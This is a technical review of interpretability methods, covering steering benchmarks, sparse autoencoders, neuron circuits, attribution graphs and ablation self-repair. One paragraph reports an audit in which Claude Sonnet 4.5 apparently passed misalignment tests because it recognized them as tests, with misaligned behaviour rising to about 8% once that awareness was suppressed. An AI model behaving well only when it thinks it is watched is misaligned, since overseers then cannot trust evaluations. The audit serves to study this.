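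A reply's score is the harmonic mean of the AI judge's ratings, each from 0 to 2, for concept ($c$), instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The score falls to zero as any one rating approaches zero, whatever the other two are, because that rating's reciprocal grows without limit. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a reply rated 2, 2 and 0, which would reward a model for ignoring the concept and answering normally, or for writing fluently about the concept and ignoring the question.

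In Jørgensen and Hansen's own runs of the benchmark, Gemma 2 9B with an alcohol feature turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

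A method's overall score is the average over all its replies, so a method with a low score may still produce some good ones. For example, an overall score of 0.15 could mean that one reply in ten scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

### Prompting came first and SAEs near the bottom

Wu and colleagues compared prompting, several kinds of training and several ways of finding a direction to add. For prompting, they had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request.

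| Method | What it uses | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Small trained edits to activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retraining of all weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
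| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction per concept | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, by label | The feature whose label is the concept | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, by detection | The feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | Main direction of variation among differences between activations | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
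| PCA | Main direction of variation among activations | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | The weights of a trained classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

*Steering scores, out of 2, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, from Wu and colleagues. Prompting edits no layer, but its scores vary because each layer has its own list of concepts.*

In the larger model, prompting scored five to eight times as high as SAE features. The subtitle's claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs is true of prompting and the difference in means, but the last three methods in the table, which are also simple, did worse than SAEs.

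ReFT-r1 is the most informative comparison here because it also steers with a single direction. It scored more than three times as high as SAE features on average, so using a single direction cannot be the main reason SAE features scored poorly. Training found a much better direction for the task than the SAE's decoder provided.

The two SAE rows show again that better detection doesn't necessarily bring better steering. AxBench also tests how well a method can separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Choosing features by their performance on labelled examples, instead of by the features' own labels, raised the SAEs' average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average steering score barely changed, from 0.165 to 0.157.

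Drawing the concepts from SAE labels helps SAEs because it ensures that every concept has a feature. But it can also hurt them when a label is wrong, and Wu and colleagues caution that the labels can be shallow. A method trained on examples of the concept doesn't depend on whether the label describes the feature correctly.

### Choosing features from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They started with the tags that users attach to their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, from cooking to law. They then looked for the feature that best matched each tag, instead of relying on an AI model's description of each feature.

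For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a cut-off $\tau$, the feature counted as predicting the tag. With $TP$ as the number of correct predictions, $FP$ as the number of false alarms and $FN$ as the number of tagged posts missed, the match score is

$$F = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

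Here $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary F1 score, which tends to be higher for common tags. The factor $k$ makes scores comparable across tags by weighting false alarms as if every tag occurred at the same rate $\pi_0$, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm then counts about ten times as much as a miss. This weighting favours high cut-offs, and therefore features that stay active through much of a post on their topic but rarely through much of a post on anything else.

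They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001. This score, from Arad and colleagues, measures how strongly a feature promotes its own tokens. They kept the 50 best of the remaining feature-tag pairs. They then clamped each feature to 20 values on 20 instructions, using some of the replies to choose the value and the others to score it.

On Gemma 2 9B, the features for several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored 0.602 and 0.580. So these features averaged roughly 0.6, three to four times the original SAE scores. Prompting still did better.

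SAEs might not match LoRA in a direct comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not test LoRA on the new concepts, which seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher on these than on AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too. The selection also favours SAEs, because the 50 best matches are by design concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature. AxBench chooses the concept first, as a user with a particular need would.

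Choosing a separate strength for each feature probably explains little of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen present it as another departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen the strength separately for each concept.

The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods were tested on the same new concepts. On the concept rating alone, feature steering nearly matched prompting, whereas it was well behind when it used 100 randomly chosen features and their Neuronpedia labels. Easier concepts would have helped both methods, so the narrower gap suggests that the tags described the features' effects better than the automatic labels did. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both sets used their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features.

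Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference, so the features steered well even though Jørgensen and Hansen had selected them almost entirely by what they detect. They call this result surprising, and it fits poorly with AxBench, where better detectors did not steer better. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that a feature active throughout a long post about baseball tracks the topic itself, while a feature can pass an easier detection test by responding to a few telltale words.

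Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure only at layer 32, but it also worked at layer 17. It did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B, where they used a public collection of SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found replies that the judge had probably marked wrongly. With a Spain feature turned up, the model wrote the comments in a piece of code in Spanish, but the judge gave the reply 0 for the concept. Wrong zeros matter especially because a single zero makes a reply's whole score zero. The judge was sometimes too generous as well. When asked to name a video channel about applying to graduate school, the model with a dinosaur feature turned up suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed" channel, and the judge gave it full marks for following the instruction. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects of the replies more generously than the AI judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found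 no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

A researcher may not need an SAE to get a useful steering direction, because every neuron already has an outgoing vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested these vectors in models with publicly available weights. They report that the vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

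Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The gate is the neuron's own activation, and steering with the vector bypasses it. To find a suitable neuron, they used the passages that activate it most, an automatic description of it and an estimate of what it contributes to the output. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then chose a neuron. The method needs no labelled examples of the target behaviour and no further training.

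The finding is some evidence against the view that neurons are too polysemantic to be useful units, and Shone and Dunlap argue in a companion study that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once. But a search through all of a model's neurons can succeed by finding only a few good ones, so its success doesn't show that a typical neuron can be used to steer the model cleanly.

The chosen neurons had more mixed results when used to detect harmful text. They generally recognized it better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

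### Why Google DeepMind turned away from SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released the Gemma Scope collections. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving SAE research lower priority. Their own evidence was about detection, and they relied on AxBench for evidence about steering.

They had tested whether SAE features could help recognize harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They compared classifiers that used these features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to handle new tricks better, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The tests included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request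 to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, while about 20 features could. Those 20 also did well on similar prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that some useful information was in the reconstruction error.

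Features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. Even this advantage may not be specific to SAEs, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods exposed such flaws in a dataset about as well.

Smith and colleagues were more concerned by the wider evidence on SAEs than by their own probing results, which they did not think were enough to justify changing course. Parallel projects had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and removing knowledge, while clear wins over strong baselines were rare and mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that such wins should have been easier to find if SAEs were a major advance.

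In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that a team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving specific safety problems with the simplest method that works. The team's main reasons were that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing that they were being tested, and that attempts at complete reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress. The team also criticized its own earlier work for measuring SAEs by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be for any practical purpose.

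Anthropic used steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The case is evidence against SAEs but supports steering, because Google DeepMind says realistic training data for this problem is hard to build. It also warns that researchers must check whether the change in behaviour comes from the reduced awareness or is a side effect of the edit.

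After the reassessment, Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it recommends that researchers build a dataset once they know what to study. Jørgensen and Hansen's later results weaken the evidence from steering but don't affect the evidence from probing.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move, shifting substantially over the past year from decomposing models into components towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. The stated reasons are the growing need to investigate misbehaviour and the risk that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. These reasons explain why the team considers such work urgent, but they don't show that decomposition has failed.

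### What a steering score leaves open

AxBench measures how well a method can add a concept to a reply without spoiling it. Prompting scores highest, even though a person can write a good prompt without knowing anything about the model's internal components, so a high score doesn't require understanding the network. That SAEs score lower than prompting is therefore a reason not to choose them for everyday control, but only weak evidence about whether networks consist of separable parts.

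A direction can also steer well without representing any one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and only towards that task. One of the tasks is writing negative text. Someone who tested only one strength would give the direction a clear but badly incomplete name. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks when used separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

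Hewitt built these vectors deliberately, and they don't show that SAE features or neurons behave the same way. A defender of SAEs could object that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to regard an SAE's directions as more natural, and invites anyone who thinks they are to define "natural" precisely. Until someone does, good steering at one strength doesn't establish what a direction represents.

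Conversely, a component can help explain a model and still steer it poorly. Gemma 2 2B's feature for the word "primary" detects the word but would score low on AxBench. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with revealing that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. That finding would hold even if a prompt changed the model's answers more effectively than those features do.

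## Editing the intermediate steps of a computation

Many behaviours depend on several components in different layers, with later components using information from earlier ones. A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, that produces a behaviour. If researchers have found the right circuit, the model should still perform the task when they ablate everything else, and should fail when they ablate only the circuit. Changing one intermediate step should also change the answer predictably.

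### Keeping only the circuit and removing only the circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, evaluate a circuit with two scores. Let $m$ be the model's average performance on a dataset, such as the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every component ablated. Then

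$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when only the circuit works normally, so it should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains without the circuit and, despite its name, should be close to 0.

Suppose the full model's logit for the correct verb exceeds its logit for the incorrect verb by an average margin of 4, which falls to 0.5 when every component is ablated. With only the circuit intact, the margin is 3.3, so faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8. With only the circuit ablated, the margin is 1.2, so completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.2. The circuit alone recovers most of the margin lost under full ablation, but the rest of the model recovers a fifth of it without the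 circuit.

Either score can mislead on its own. If either of two neurons can produce the behaviour alone, a circuit containing just one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other neuron still produces the behaviour after the ablation. If the model needs both neurons, a circuit containing just one has a perfect completeness of 0 because ablating that neuron destroys the behaviour, but its faithfulness is also 0. Both scores use averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can still score 1.

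Marks and colleagues use mean ablation and, for sentences built from a template, average activations separately at each token position. This preserves the information that a verb should come next, so the scores measure how the model chooses between "is" and "are" rather than how it predicts a verb at all.

### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues looked for the circuits that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature at each token position as a separate component. They also treated the reconstruction errors, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, as components, so that a circuit could include parts of the computation that no feature explained. They chose components using integrated gradients on pairs of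 sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", then measured faithfulness on new openings.

The task had four versions, some with a second noun between the subject and the verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb must be singular although the nearest noun is plural. On average, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's preference, and ablating a few of them eliminated the preference. Some of these components were reconstruction errors, and leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The researchers started the faithfulness test at layer 2 because earlier components tend to respond to particular words, which may not recur in new sentences. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model identifies "athlete" as singular.

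For sentences like the one about the athlete, Marks and colleagues kept only the 86 strongest components so that they could label them all. This smaller circuit has a much lower faithfulness of 0.21, which means that it recovers only about a fifth of the model's preference. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that interrupts the sentence. At the end of the clause, the attention blocks carry the subject's number to features that promote the matching verb form. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to handle the two constructions in much the same way.

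### Why neuron circuits looked so large

When Marks and colleagues repeated the search with neurons, they needed about 1,500 of them to explain half of the model's performance. They counted any coordinate of an internal vector as a neuron, including the coordinates of an MLP block's output, so this result may be a weaker argument for SAEs than it seemed.

Arora and colleagues compared hidden neurons with output coordinates on the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. With the same attribution method, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller, probably because each hidden neuron's outgoing vector is spread over thousands of output coordinates. A circuit made of output coordinates therefore has to include many of them to preserve one neuron's contribution.

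When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to select both hidden neurons and SAE features, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. With RelP, they were about as small as circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. A RelP circuit of about 200 neurons was near-perfect on both faithfulness and completeness, even counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, has about 459,000 neurons in total. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of hidden neurons were also far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and about as compact as SAE circuits.

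The two studies used different models, so the 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M would not necessarily shrink to 15. But subject-verb agreement is no longer good evidence that neurons are a worse unit than learned features. Some of the neurons have recognizable roles. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one of the most important neurons at the subject is in layer 17 and responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers, where they help select the verb form.

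A short list of neurons doesn't show how they interact, so Arora and colleagues also tested circuits by removing connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. To keep faithfulness above 0.8, they had to retain about 100,000 connections, far more than anyone could examine by hand.

### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier that relied on the wrong information. Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features on which the classifier's accuracy depends. A person then examines the texts that activate each feature and the words whose probabilities it affects, and the researchers ablate every feature judged irrelevant to the task. Nobody has to know in advance what the bias is, or collect labelled examples in which the right and wrong signals disagree.

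"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. It trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore get the training examples right by learning gender, profession or a mixture of the two. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

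The circuit contained 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responds to nursing terms such as "RN".

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
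| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Built on similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features ablated with the help of gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated with the help of gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

*Results on the balanced test data, from Marks and colleagues. Gender accuracy treats "professor" as a prediction of "man" and "nurse" as a prediction of "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%. The last column gives profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.*

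The original classifier mostly detected gender. Ablating the 55 features removed nearly all of its dependence on gender and raised profession accuracy by 27 percentage points, without changing the classifier's weights. Marks and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the edited activations. Although the training data still included only male professors and female nurses, the retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

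Human judgement also compared well with label-based selection. Ablating the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced data gave the same profession accuracy as SHIFT and a lower score for the worst group. The comparison with neurons is less informative because Marks and colleagues again counted coordinates of internal vectors as neurons. They could interpret almost none of these, so they had to select them using gender labels.

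Gender bias is easy to recognize because many of the features respond to pronouns or women's names. People might miss a less familiar bias, and a larger model could spread it over many more features.

### From Dallas to Austin

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model might also identify Texas first, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

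The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contribute to one answer and how they affect one another. To build these graphs, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Like an ordinary transcoder, it approximates the model's MLP blocks, but each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the block outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph combines these features with the original model's attention patterns and with error terms for whatever the transcoder misses. Each connection has an attribution score. Because a full graph can have millions of connections, the researchers kept only the most influential parts and manually grouped features with related meanings.

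In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, and the model itself may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph by editing Claude, clamping each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers settled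 the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

### Replacing Texas with California

Suppressing a group of features can show that the group matters, but many different answers would count as a success. Replacing the features for one state with those for another tests a much more specific prediction. Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

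After the edit, the model output "Sacramento", the capital of the inserted state, which is good evidence that later layers use these features as an intermediate answer. If the model had relied mainly on the shortcut from Dallas, the output should have remained "Austin". If the edit had only made words related to California more likely, "California" or "Los Angeles" would have been just as likely as "Sacramento".

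Replacements with other places also worked, but places that were not US states needed larger activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit. An edit is therefore more likely to succeed if the researcher can raise the activation until the expected answer appears than if it has to be fixed in advance.

### Rhymes and sums

An edit can also show when a model takes a step. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" at each token position in turn, which changed the final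 word only when the edit was at the line break. The model had apparently selected candidate rhymes before writing the line, although the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method in detail, reports a case where the effects of edits were only partly predictable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, some features determine the last digit of the answer while others estimate its size. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Both edits changed the last digit without affecting the answer's approximate size, but doubling the remaining digit explains the new last digit only in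 the first case.

### How well attribution graphs predict edits

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, since a few striking examples could be luck. For pairs of features, they compared the influence of one on the other in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made identical changes in the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more in subsequent layers, particularly in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting a feature's effect on the next layer than its effect many layers later.

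Some agreement between graphs and edits is also automatic. Both keep the model's attention patterns fixed, and the edits prevent indirect effects within the range of layers being edited, so the direct effects on other features in that range are guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final answer as the most important evidence. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

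Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Anthropic made the method available for popular open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Several groups have reproduced many of the original findings, according to a later review of circuit research introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and written with researchers from five organizations. But in many of the graphs, the error terms are so prevalent that researchers can't trace the important steps.

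The review also points out that each graph covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The choice of components may even hide the general method. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas the graphs show separate features for many specific combinations of digits.

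### The same question with neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of transcoder features. They asked, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the five highest logits. After excluding 12 neurons that turned up in every dataset, they had a circuit of 257. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into the same kinds of group as in the Claude study:

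- two neurons for Dallas
- two for Texas
- six for "capital"
- six for "state"
- four for "say a capital"
- three for "say Austin"

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

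Neurons in a different model can play roles notably similar to those of Claude's transcoder features. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for, and some of the neurons fit their group only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Steering the 23 neurons tests only whether each group has an influence. It doesn't show that these neurons could produce the answer without the other 234.

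Arora and colleagues selected a separate strength for each group, which gave every group several chances to change the answer. Five successes out of six are hard to judge without knowing how often random groups of active neurons succeed when researchers search for the best strength in the same way. The prediction for the "Texas" neurons was also less specific than in Claude, because any other state's capital would have confirmed it.

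A test of a single neuron covered more questions and used milder edits. Arora and colleagues took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution score, which is in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the state is available inside the model and that the neuron helps turn it into a capital. The neuron may also affect which question the model answers, since "Texas" would be correct if the question asked only for the state containing Dallas.

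All 50 questions follow the same template, as do the sentences within each version of the agreement task. Arora and colleagues also traced agreement circuits without matched pairs of singular and plural sentences, and hidden neurons again gave the smallest circuits. However, those sentences still came from the same templates. The results may not carry over to ordinary text, where the same question can be worded in many ways and the relevant words can appear anywhere.

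Selecting neurons by their descriptions can also leave out important ones. In a separate study of 10,000 additions, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer, and found at least one for every digit from 0 to 9. One neuron's scores separated sums ending in 7 from all other sums almost perfectly, yet its description refers to years in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. Anyone choosing neurons for an arithmetic circuit by their descriptions would probably have missed it.

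## What happens when components are switched off

Researchers test circuits by ablating components, assuming that this removes a component's contribution and does nothing else. But a behaviour can continue after an important component is ablated because other components carry the same information. Ablation can also create activations that no ordinary input would produce, which can break the behaviour even if the component matters little to it.

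### How later layers make up for a loss

The early evidence concerns attention heads. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information.

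Researchers call the gap self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

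When McGrath and colleagues ablated a middle layer of their model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the likeliest token and now lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the attention layer also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the attention layer's work.

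Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, in several model families and on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Part of it comes from normalization, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains is magnified:

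$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 20, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11, so a 2% rescaling offsets nearly four fifths of the 0.5 loss. On the tokens where a head mattered most, normalization offset about 30% of its direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough.

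### Backups or counterweights?

The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John", and three heads help write the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the names, normally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Single ablations therefore understate the importance of both groups, since the backups make up for the loss of the main heads but do little while those heads are working.

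Gong and colleagues address this by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already off, and ranking the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead switched off sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just how badly the model is disturbed. The method requires researchers to already know the main components.

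"Backup" suggests a component that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were active all along. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting these core neurons' signal, they varied it gradually. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

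$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the core neurons more strongly as their signal grows. A component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a bend. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the components' behaviour at doses in between. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads tested followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

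On this account, ablation removes suppression that was already active before the edit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, where they found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions without any ablation in five of seven model families. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task and chose components linked to words about truth and falsity, so their result doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere.

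### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

The same experiments show why the "off" value matters. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two matching statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, then clamping it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Clamping it to 3 gives a dose of 0 and removes the distinction. Clamping it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 3 / (−2) = −3, which is a signal for "false" three times as strong as the one the false statement produces. On the false statement, the same clamp gives a dose of +3 and exaggerates the correct signal. Zero ablation would therefore harm one answer and help the other without removing the neuron's information from either.

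Mean ablation is neutral here only if the neuron's average is 3. For another pair of statements with values of 3.6 and 3.4, clamping the neuron to 3 gives a dose of −5 on the first. So even mean ablation can give a large dose when a neuron barely distinguishes between the two statements.

Zero ablation also tends to disturb normalization more. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation magnified the remaining stream on every token where the head mattered most, compared with 98.75% for mean ablation and 90.66% for values taken from unrelated text. Zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits needed more components to maintain performance under zero ablation, which fits the idea that zeros disrupt the components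 that remain.

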